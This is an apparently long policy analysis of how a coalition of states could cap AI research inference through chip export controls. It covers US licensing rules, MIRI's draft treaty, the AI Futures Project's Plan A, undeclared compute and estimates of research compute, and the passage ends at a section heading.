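US export rules cover chips made in Taiwan because they apply to foreign products that depend on American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the worldwide version of this rule survived the latest changes. Exports of advanced chips to about 40 countries already needed a licence before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A licence can carry conditions on what the buyer does. For example, the Commerce Department's January 2026 policy on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires buyers to screen their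 own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

The most ambitious use of control over chip supply so far was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, just before it left office. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule's three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. All other countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Malaysia, were in a middle tier. Each of these could import up to 49,901 H100e in total through 2027, not counting small purchases and purchases by specially approved companies.

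In the first ten months of 2026, the sites in Johor and Batam added seven times the combined allowance of Malaysia and Indonesia. A company from a middle-tier country could have applied for approval to hold more, up to about 270,000 H100e by the end of 2026, which would have been just enough for the first part of Stargate UAE.

The rule also set limits based on who owned the chips. An American company that wanted general permission to build in the middle tier had to keep at least 50% of its AI compute in the United States and at least 75% in the United States and the top-tier allies. It could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. CSIS cites industry data showing that over half of all AI data-center capacity was already in the United States and over three quarters in the top tier as a whole, so these limits would mostly have preserved the existing distribution. Oracle was an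 exception, because its planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have exceeded the 7% limit.

The rule's inspection terms might have been its most useful part for a coalition enforcing a cap. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded when the rule came out, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND explained that approved companies would have to account for their chips twice a year and admit American inspectors. He also described checking a chip's location by timing its replies to messages from computers in known places. These checks could confirm that chips were where their owners said. A cap on research inference would also require inspecting the jobs the chips were running, which the rule didn't provide for.

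In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so none of it took effect. For the next year and a half the United States had no general replacement, though the older licence requirements for China and some other countries remained.

The withdrawal freed the Gulf states from the country limits, but it also closed a route to large purchases without a separate licence for each shipment. Their terms now come mostly from bilateral deals and individual licences. If a company on Washington's pre-approved list for the Emirates broke a cap, Washington could presumably punish it quickly by removing it from the list. Outsiders can't see the licences, so they can't tell whether any Gulf buyer has already accepted limits on how it uses its chips.

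### The November 2026 rule and remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, replaced the Diffusion Rule with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule formally rescinds the old one and, according to Holland & Knight, also abolishes the approval programme for foreign data centers. A coalition that wanted to inspect chips abroad would therefore have to rebuild most of the system for doing so. The new rule makes the seller responsible for finding out who rents the chips, instead of setting a limit for each country.

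A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a foreign data center that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to Chinese companies, or to companies from other countries under American arms embargoes. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that this equals 758 H100s or five racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The seller has to collect the data center's own checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data center refuses, BIS will presume the seller knew of the Chinese customers unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

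The new threshold would have covered at least one well-known case. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish news report that draws on the Wall Street Journal, describes how the Shanghai start-up INF Tech got access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips, housed in 32 racks in Indonesia. The contract was worth about $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. The racks total about 83 million units, nearly seven times the threshold.

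The rule also applies to chips after their sale. Chips already installed in a foreign data center can come under the licence requirement if the operator later starts renting them to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even if the current holder had no part in the original export. A supply-based cap could work the same way, by requiring a licence for research inference above some limit. The Commerce Department has broad authority over chip exports and can change the rules without Congress, so a willing president could perhaps cap research on American chips abroad sooner than Congress could pass a cap for American companies at home.

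US law still covers remote access only in part. The November rule regulates shipments of chips and changes in their use, but not the sale of computing time. It does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because those chips were never exported. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access directly. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) noted at the time that BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports. In December the bill was still waiting in the Senate, and some lawmakers hoped to attach such proposals to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

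BIS claims it can already act against many rentals. It now reads a 2023 rule as having always required a licence for chips going to a data center where a Chinese company uses more than half of the compute. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments contestable, and many operators had understood such rentals to be legal. If courts agreed with BIS, some of the chips in Johor might have arrived illegally, and Washington could threaten their operators with penalties as well as a loss of future supply.

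The rule is designed mainly to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, and it might work less well against research inference. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several that operate as one. Inference for AI research is much easier to spread across separate sites than a large training run. A developer that rented 700 H100s from each of 50 unrelated operators would have 35,000 and might stay below the threshold at every site. BIS could argue that the developer's own software links the sites, but each seller would see only one small customer.

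### Chips already sold and hostile hosts

Any control that works through supply weakens once the chips are delivered. An operator with Chinese tenants that fails to get a licence within the rule's 90-day transition may lose future imports, but BIS has no obvious way to switch off the chips the operator already has. The threat is still serious, because without new chips an operator's share of world compute would halve in about nine months. But its existing chips would keep running, and could run more AI researchers as inference became more efficient.

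Host states can also retaliate. A government that resented an American cap on its territory could refuse entry to auditors, demand that American clouds serve local developers, or in the extreme seize the chips. The Emirates could withhold some of the investment they have promised to American data centers. Washington has prepared for part of this, and BIS lists import restrictions and a lower status under export controls among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion of its rule. Such threats probably work better on Malaysia, which depends on chip imports for a new industry, than on a large state such as India or Brazil. They could also make a government less willing to join a coalition voluntarily.

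The United States also does not fully control the chip supply, which depends on Taiwanese packaging, South Korean memory, and Dutch and Japanese factory equipment. The Match Act, another bill before Congress, would press allies to restrict sales of that equipment to China, which implies that its sponsors think the allies aren't doing enough. If Taiwan and South Korea, which make the chips, stayed outside the coalition, they could challenge a supply-based cap.

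### Who would enforce the terms

BIS has few people for the work it already does. On the ChinaTalk podcast, Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, said that checking data centers without a baseline of where the chips are is like looking for a needle in a haystack. Two senators introduced four export-control and technology bills in August 2026. One would let the bureau hire up to 25 outside specialists at a time. Another would extend the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten, because smuggling operations often take more than five years to uncover and prosecute, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes*. Penalties that arrived five years later would do little to enforce a cap meant to slow research over months.

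Chip companies can do some of the checking themselves. Nvidia no longer sells to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, and in December it said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its location tracking. These measures depend on Nvidia's goodwill and market position. JPMorgan analysts put Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers at 39%, down from more than 80% in 2023–25. Much of the rest presumably goes to other American chip designers, so Washington would keep its claim over the chips but have to deal with more suppliers.

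Operators that want to comply face legal uncertainty. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90-day transition, and warns that current contracts may not entitle operators to the customer information they now need. A cap would require even more information, because it would depend on the customer's activity as well as its nationality. The November rule contains one small precedent for a rule based on activity, the exemption for recommender systems, which relies on a report filed online.

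### Would buyers turn to Chinese chips?

Critics of strict export terms argue that they drive customers away. CSIS expected middle-tier countries to resent the Diffusion Rule for keeping them a generation behind. It thought the greater risk was that they would slowly drift from American control, with a group of them building a modest AI industry of their own. It also expected them to favour open models, which anyone can download and run, and which the rule's controls on model weights did not cover. China is the largest contributor to open models. A holdout with enough chips could run a Chinese one as an AI researcher without involving an American developer.

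A bipartisan Senate bill from May 2026 is poor evidence that strict terms on AI chips push buyers to Huawei. The bill would create a $500 million fund to help finance purchases of American products. According to the bill, foreign governments increasingly buy Chinese digital technology, but it attributes this trend to low prices, as reported in Reuters' *US lawmakers seek to undercut Chinese AI and tech sales abroad* (2026). It also covers everything from telecoms equipment to cloud services.

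Many buyers probably won't switch to Chinese chips soon, mainly because Chinese companies already want more chips than they can get. CSIS, though critical of the Diffusion Rule, agreed that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term. Switching becomes more likely after 2030 if Huawei's output grows as in Epoch AI's optimistic case and it has chips to spare. If a Saudi or Malaysian company bought those chips, American supply controls would not reach them, and only the company's own government could apply a cap to them.

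## What four possible coalitions would leave outside

No states have agreed to cap research inference, so the coalitions below are scenarios. Each one after the first includes all the members of the one before it and adds more.

| Coalition | Members it adds |
|---|---|
| United States alone | United States |
| With treaty allies | Europe including the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Taiwan |
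| With host countries | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore |
| With China | China |

Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States, but it fits best with the allies because it depends on American arms and is central to the chip supply. None of the four coalitions includes India, Brazil or Israel.

### The outside share of each coalition

The location figures start from the customs count, which puts 72% of the world's AI compute in the United States, 10% in China and 18% elsewhere. Europe has about 4 points of that 18%, and Malaysia, Indonesia and the Gulf together have about 3. Analysts can't place the remaining 11 points by country, and the table assumes half of those are in allied countries.

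The ownership figures start from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post that uses Epoch AI's data and puts American cloud providers at about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold since 2022, or 80%. Chinese companies own about 9%, which leaves 11% for everyone else. Nobody has published a breakdown of that 11%. The table gives 2 points to companies from the host countries, since Americans run some of the sites in Johor and Batam. It gives half of the other 9 to companies from allied countries.

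| Coalition | Outside share by location | Range | Outside share by owner | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 100 − 72 = 28% | 20–28% | 100 − 80 = 20% | 9–29% |
| With treaty allies | 28 − 4 − 5.5 = 18.5% | 13–24% | 20 − 4.5 = 15.5% | 11–20% |
| With host countries | 18.5 − 3 = 15.5% | 10–21% | 15.5 − 2 = 13.5% | 9–18% |
| With China | 15.5 − 10 = 5.5% | 0–11% | 13.5 − 9 = 4.5% | 0–9% |

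By location, the share outside a US-only coalition would fall from 28% to about 20% if most of the unplaced chips were on their way to American buyers. The ranges in the other rows hold the American and Chinese shares fixed and vary only how much of the unplaced compute belongs to allies, from none to all. The decimals let readers follow the arithmetic, but the figures are uncertain by several percentage points either way.

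China and the allies as a group would each add roughly 10 percentage points to the coalition's share of compute, while the host countries would add only 3. If research elsewhere stayed constant, the 90% cap from the earlier example would produce a worldwide cut of about 65% with the United States alone, 73% with its allies added, 76% with the host countries added as well, and 85% with China too. The United States accounts for most of the cut in every case, so whether it adopts a cap matters far more than which other countries join.

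Whether chips are counted by location or by owner matters most when the United States acts alone, because American companies own many chips abroad. Once the allies and hosts have joined, much the same chips remain outside the coalition under either count, and most of them are in China.

### What governments have agreed so far

The Trump administration is unlikely to adopt a cap, alone or with others. The accord that Trump signed with six technology executives in September is voluntary and consists largely of audits. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A cap would therefore probably require another president, or an incident serious enough to change Trump's mind.

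American allies already cooperate with Washington on chips, mainly to secure their supply. CNAS thinks the newest forum, the American-led Pax Silica, has a vital role in coordinating allies and making semiconductor supply chains more resilient. This cooperation covers who makes chips and who can get them, whereas a cap would restrict what buyers do with them. Still, the states in the chip supply chain are the ones that could write a cap into terms of sale, so using a forum where they already meet would save time. Allied protests against the AI Diffusion Rule suggest that allies would want a say in the terms.

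The host countries have less choice. The Emirates have already agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for chips. In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the American partnerships with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia could become models for later ones. But it warns that the United States may be running out of time to build them as China improves its chips and expands its cloud services abroad. Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore have been under the new American licence requirement since November. Washington could offer to ease the requirement in return for their cooperation, but it has also given them a grievance. If the United States and its allies adopted a cap, getting the host countries to join might be the easiest step, because their data centres need new chips every year.

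China is in regular talks with the United States about AI risk, though not about limits on compute. In September the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House described a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", while China's State Council used the term AI throughout. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue was to meet by November.

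Before the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

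At the Shenzhen summit, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said afterwards (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance, a minor outlet, also reports an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety but gives no details (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Chips seem to have been left out, at least in public. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned them, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, though Washington had tightened its export rules three days earlier. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen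 even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Everything the two governments have agreed to on AI so far can work without either side knowing how many chips the other has. Unlike a hotline, a cap would require an inventory of each side's chips.

### The same coalitions in 2031

Europe 2031 is the most useful published forecast here because it divides the world's AI compute by region. It puts the United States at a little under 70% in 2031, China at 15%, Europe at 5%, and other countries at 11%.

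The 11% for other countries has to be divided among allies, hosts and the rest. Of the capacity at gigawatt-scale sites announced in these countries, the allies outside Europe (South Korea and Canada) have 32%, the Gulf hosts (the Emirates and Saudi Arabia) 36%, and India and Brazil 32%. If the 11% divides in the same way, the allies outside Europe would have about 3.5 percentage points, the Gulf 4, and India and Brazil 3.5.

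| Coalition in 2031 | Outside share in gigawatts | Outside share in H100e (rough) |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 100 − 69 = 31% | 24% |
| With treaty allies | 31 − 5 − 3.5 = 22.5% | 15% |
| With host countries | 22.5 − 4 = 18.5% | 11% |
| With China | 18.5 − 15 = 3.5% | 4% |

The H100e column adjusts for China's less efficient chips. If a gigawatt in China still ran only about 40% as many H100e as one elsewhere in 2031, China would have 15% of the gigawatts but about 7% of the H100e, and every other region's share of the H100e would be about a tenth larger than its share of the gigawatts.

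The American share is the weakest number in the forecast because the forecasters calculated it by subtracting the other regions' shares from 100%. If the figures for China, Europe and the other countries were each 3 points too low, the American figure would be 9 points too high. The inputs also measure different things. China's share comes from data on who owns chips, and Europe's comes from a list of sites. A Chinese-owned chip in Malaysia could count towards both China and the other countries.

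The forecasters assume China's share will rise from 11% to 15%, following unpublished work by the AI Futures Project. Epoch AI's projections for Huawei suggest instead that the share will fall unless China gets more foreign chips. According to HeadTopics, Trump suggested in November that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once newer chips had replaced them.

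Policy changes would make the forecast less accurate in the next few years than later. The forecasters expect growth in the world's compute to slow from about 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print the finest circuits. When compute grows 2.2 times a year, more than half of it is less than a year old, but at 1.25 times only a fifth is. If a coalition formed in 2031, the location of most chips would have been decided years earlier.

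The forecasters' world total of 370 GW leaves some room for error. They expect about 700 of the printing machines to exist by 2031, enough in theory to make chips for 780 to 870 GW from 2026 onwards. If half that capacity went to AI, the limit would be 390 to 430 GW. Memory or packaging production could fall short of that limit, but a shortage would change the regional shares only if it affected some buyers more than others.

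### MIRI's draft agreement

Two groups have described in detail what an agreement that included China might contain. Both versions start with the United States and China and add all other countries later. By the customs count, a coalition of just those two countries would leave 18% of the world's AI compute outside, about the same share as a coalition of the United States and all its treaty allies would.

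The more restrictive design is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to delay, possibly for decades, AI that is far better than people at every cognitive task. The United States and China would govern the treaty through an executive council, which could later admit other states.

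The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ceiling is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, would have exceeded it, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Companies could keep running existing models for customers but could not do research that leads towards superintelligence. That ban would also cover research done by models, so it amounts to capping inference for such research at zero.

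Members would move their chips into declared data centers, where monitors could check what the chips were doing. Any site outside the monitoring system could hold at most 16 H100e, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. This limit makes much more sense when compared with the treaty's own thresholds than with the largest known training runs. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^24 in about four years, but they would need almost 2,000 years to reach 5 × 10^26.

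Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity data, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and national intelligence to find the chips. They expect the two powers to bring in nearly everyone else through their influence, offers of access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. That seems realistic for countries that import all their chips. India seems harder to persuade, because other powers would probably want its friendship.

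They insist on worldwide membership because they think a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

The other, more permissive design comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In its announcement, the group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, but considers it plausible enough to aim for.

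*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, describes how it would work. The two governments would first take joint control of new chips by telling the few companies that design and make them to sell only to licensed customers, and by putting auditors in the factories. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centers that the other government could inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. From the early 2030s, both countries would raise a shared limit on what models could do, by the same amount and at the same time.

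In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, Rodriguez and Cox add that each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check the results. They put the cost of the monitoring hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, or perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data center. Other countries would join after the United States and China, and Astral Codex Ten describes these later members as something like observers, who would follow the rules in return for data centers, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

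Plan A is broader than a cap on research inference. It would first pause frontier training, and it would require companies to publish their research so that nobody gained much from a secret discovery. In *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau calls the publication rule the strangest and most important part of the plan and expects disputes over what counts as AI research. A regulator enforcing a cap on research inference would have to settle much the same question. The chip inventory would be the same for both.

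### Undeclared compute

Both designs have to deal with undeclared compute, meaning chips that no party has reported or can monitor. This requires confirming that known data centers do only what their owners say and also that there are no hidden ones, which is harder.

Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects the two governments to find 98.5% of existing chips, and credits the estimate to the plan's supplement on covert projects. The figure is second-hand but consistent with what else is known of the plan. Rodriguez and Cox similarly estimate that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centers that governments could declare.

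The missing 1.5% is probably the share of its own chips that each country could hide, although the blog applies the figure both to the world's chips and to China's. In the plan's scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e when the world has about 200 million, which is only 0.25% of the total. If China had 15% of those 200 million, 1.5% of its stock would be 450,000, close to the scenario's figure.

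| Stock | Total (H100e) | 1.5% of it (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| World, H100e sold since 2022 | 20 million | 300,000 |
| World, late 2026 | 50 million | 750,000 |
| China, late 2026 | 5 million | 75,000 |

A hidden stock of 300,000 H100e would equal the largest site in the world in June 2025. A hidden stock of 75,000 would be slightly smaller than Huawei's data center at Horinger.

Current knowledge of China's chips is far from 98.5% complete. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled chips alone differ by about 1.3 million H100e, more than a quarter of China's present stock. Sales records don't close this gap because they don't show where a chip goes after a smuggler buys it. Beijing could close most of the gap by opening its companies' records and data centers to inspection. Two cooperating governments might account for 98.5% of each other's chips, but neither could do so if the other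 resisted.

Chips that run AI researchers are easier to hide than chips that train a large model, because they can be spread over many sites. A single site with 300,000 H100e would draw well over 200 megawatts and would be visible to satellites or grid operators. If the same chips were spread over 100 sites, each site would need roughly 2.4 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized factory. Keeping every site below MIRI's limit of 16 H100e would take almost 19,000 sites, which would be much harder to keep secret.

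A strict cap would also make the hidden chips matter more. Suppose that half of all compute goes to capabilities research before the cap, and the cap cuts this by 90%. Research on declared chips would then use about 5% of the world's compute. If the hidden 1.5% were used only for research, it would equal about 30% of the declared research, compared with 3% before the cap. In the online discussion after the AI Futures Project announced the plan, a defender made a similar argument against shutting down the chip industry altogether, saying that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A, where the declared stock keeps growing, but might gain a lot if everyone else had stopped.

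A cheat's gains would be limited. A critic in the same discussion said that chips tend to fail after about five years of use, so a hidden stock would wear out without new supplies. The critic also thought espionage was more than 70% likely to expose such a project. Both are guesses, though Plan A would put auditors in chip factories, which gives some support to the point about supplies. The AI Futures Project calculates that a project with only the missing 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten.

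Military and intelligence data centers may be a bigger gap than hidden ones. Each government knows that the other has classified computing, and neither would willingly admit foreign inspectors. An agreement could exempt those sites up to an agreed size, but the exempt chips would then count toward the outside share.

### Whether Washington and Beijing would sign

The usual objection to Plan A is political. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman accepts that governments can observe large data centers and chip factories much more easily than ordinary software development. But he doubts that being able to see the chips would make the two powers agree on what to do about them. He also objects that the plan treats the countries hosting the data centers as convenient locations, when they have governments and interests of their own. Malaysia and the Emirates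 are among these countries.

Friedman's sharpest criticism is of the plan to place large data centers where either side could destroy them if the deal collapsed, so that neither could use them to race ahead. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side's weapons can survive an attack, but data centers can't. Because they are also valuable, a government that feared losing them might seize or destroy them first, perhaps during a false alarm.

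*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a different problem. The plan explains in detail how each government would monitor the other's chips, but it has no procedure for deciding what to do with that information. A cap on research inference would partly avoid this problem because the parties could agree on the limit in advance, though they would still need a way to change it.

Astral Codex Ten, which defends the plan, argues that Beijing shares many of Washington's worries about uncontrolled AI and is also behind in the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. China's official position is at least compatible with that, since Xi called in Shenzhen for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety. A tie would be harder to accept in Washington, because the leader would give up more than the follower. Defenders reply that a crisis could change what American politicians will accept, and that it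 helps to have a plan ready when it does. Nobody can test that reply in advance, but it weakens the objection that the plan is unpopular now.

In the discussion of Plan A, a critic guessed that announcing it would cause a stock-market crash 30 to 50% as large as dismantling the chip industry would. Someone replied that investors would also see a good chance of the pause ending soon. Either way, a president would have to announce the deal knowing that share prices would probably fall that day.

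Some critics object to chip tracking as the start of a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares that objection to a Washington insider's complaint that people in Silicon Valley treat ordinary regulation as if it required a world dictatorship. The comparison is fair for a rule covering large data centers, which already report to utilities, tax authorities and planners. It is less convincing for MIRI's limit of 16 H100e, which would bring many universities and small companies under international monitoring.

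Friedman thinks more modest cooperation with China is possible, such as crisis hotlines, common tests for specific catastrophic capabilities, notifications between the two governments, and managed access to declared civilian data centers. The agreements of September and November already provide for an incident channel, and Bessent expected the two sides to compare testing methods. Managed access would help a cap most because it would let each government start counting the other's chips, but the published accounts of the two summits do not mention it.

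## How much AI research the outside compute could run

The outside shares above count all AI chips equally, but most of the world's AI chips aren't used for frontier AI research. They rank videos, answer chatbot users or run other companies' software in the cloud. How much research could go on outside a coalition depends on who uses the chips there, how much of their compute they use for research, and how good their chips and models are.

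### From chips to research compute

Multiplying four numbers gives a rough estimate of a bloc's research compute:

research compute = W × b × d × r

W is the world's stock of AI compute, and b is the bloc's share of it. Frontier developers use a fraction d of the bloc's compute and devote a fraction r of their compute to research, which includes experiments, training, and running models as AI researchers.

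The best evidence on d is American. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated in May that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply between them at the end of 2025. The figures below for each developer come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the last column gives 5% of each.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% range | 5% of it |
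|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 87,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 79,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 60,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 50,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 31,000 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | | 306,000 |

OpenAI's figure is among the most reliable because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centers, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that this power ran the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives nearly the same result, 1.64 million H100e. Anthropic's figure depends mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because Epoch AI had to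 judge how much of their compute went to their AI labs and how much to advertising, cloud customers and other uses.

About 15 million H100e had gone to the United States by the end of 2025, so the five developers used roughly 40% of the American stock, if you ignore the chips they used abroad. Some of the 15 million had been sold but were not yet running. Installation takes about three months, so Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide were in operation. If the same share of American chips was running, the five developers used about half of the running chips. The calculations below use 40%, since the national shares also include chips that have been delivered but not switched on.

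The American fraction is probably rising. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. Epoch AI illustrates the effect with two developers that start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing at OpenAI's pace, which would give them about 40% after two and a half years. Recent spending is consistent with this trend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

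Reported figures suggest that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customer inference in 2025. Anthropic spent more than half of its compute budget on research and training that year. So 50% is a fair starting point for r, the research fraction, for an American developer without a cap. Nearly all of that research compute goes to capabilities. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its research and development compute to safety in a sample week of July 2026.

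Epoch AI's estimates cover only American developers, so there are no comparable figures for Chinese ones. The calculations assume that Chinese frontier developers use 30% of China's compute and use half of that for research. The 30% would be right if the large internet companies held about 60% of the country's chips and used half of them for frontier AI, the share Epoch AI roughly guesses for Google and Meta. They show some sign of buying on that scale. *The Co-Design*, a newsletter from China AI Dispatch, relays a Reuters report that ByteDance has booked half of the production line for Huawei's Ascend 950, and that Alibaba and Tencent are each taking hundreds of thousands of units. If production matches Epoch AI's forecast, ByteDance would get over 500,000 chips. At roughly half an H100 each, they would equal about 5% of the compute in China.

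Countries other than the United States and China have few frontier developers of their own, and the table assumes that those developers use 5% of the compute there. It also assumes a world total of 50 million H100e in late 2026.

| Bloc | Share of world compute (b) | Used by frontier developers (d) | Spent on research (r) | Research compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, no cap | 72% | 40% | 50% | 7,200,000 |
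| United States, research capped at 5% | 72% | 40% | 5% | 720,000 |
| China | 10% | 30% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) | 750,000 |
| Other countries | 18% | 5% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) | 225,000 |

Countries outside the United States have 28% of the world's AI compute, but on these numbers they do only about 12% of its frontier research. An American cap that cut research by 90% would therefore reduce the world's research compute by 79%, from about 8.2 million H100e to 1.7 million, if research elsewhere stayed constant. The estimate from chip counts alone was a 65% reduction. Of the research that remained, 58% would be outside the United States, most of it in China.

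### The cap at which China would match the United States

Chinese developers match American ones when the two sides have equal research compute. The world's stock appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out, so the uncertainty about the world total doesn't matter. The American research fraction at the crossover is

r = (0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50) ÷ (0.72 × 0.40) = 0.015 ÷ 0.288 ≈ 5%

The AI Futures Project's 70/25/5 split leaves American companies at most 5% of their compute for capabilities research, which is almost exactly the share at which developers outside the coalition could match them. If published safety work helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, American developers would keep a lead of about two to one.

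The answer depends a good deal on some of the inputs and hardly at all on others. Each row below changes one input and keeps the rest fixed.

| Input | Lower value | Crossover | Higher value | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American share of world compute (72%) | 69% | 5.4% | 80% | 4.7% |
| Fraction used by American developers (40%) | 30% | 6.9% | 60% | 3.5% |
| Chinese share of world compute (10%) | 8% | 4.2% | 12.5% | 6.5% |
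| Fraction used by Chinese developers (30%) | 15% | 2.6% | 67% | 11.6% |
| Chinese research fraction (50%) | 30% | 3.1% | 80% | 8.3% |

The 80% is the share of the world's compute that American cloud providers own, and the 12.5% includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Both adjustments matter less than how far China concentrates its chips. The 67% in the table comes from a 2025 essay in which AI Futures Project, defending its forecasts, imagined China putting two thirds of its compute into one national effort. If China pooled all its compute and used half of it for research, the crossover would be about 17%. If it stopped serving customers and used all of it for research, the crossover would be about 35%.

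Chinese companies would give up a lot by using their chips for AI research. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts that a shortage would raise prices most for access to the best models. The more customers will pay for inference, the more a company loses by using its chips for research, and the less likely it is to do so unless the state compensates it or orders it to.

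Country totals also don't show the size of the largest project. At the end of 2025 China had about 2 million H100e. A Chinese project with two thirds of that, using half for research, would have had about 690,000 H100e for research, less than the 870,000 that OpenAI alone could have used without a cap. With research capped at 5%, OpenAI would have had 87,000, an eighth of the Chinese project's amount. Even one Chinese company might have had more than OpenAI under the cap. AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's compute. If it used half of that for research, it would have had about 110,000 H100e at the end of that year, though its share may have changed since the estimate.

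The 5% crossover applies to a limit on all capabilities research, and would be different for a cap on research inference alone. If every developer used a fifth of its research compute to run AI researchers, as in the earlier example, Chinese developers would use 0.3% of the world's compute this way. American developers would match them by using about 1% of their own compute to run AI researchers, and could still use as much as they liked for training and experiments.

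### How many AI researchers that compute could run

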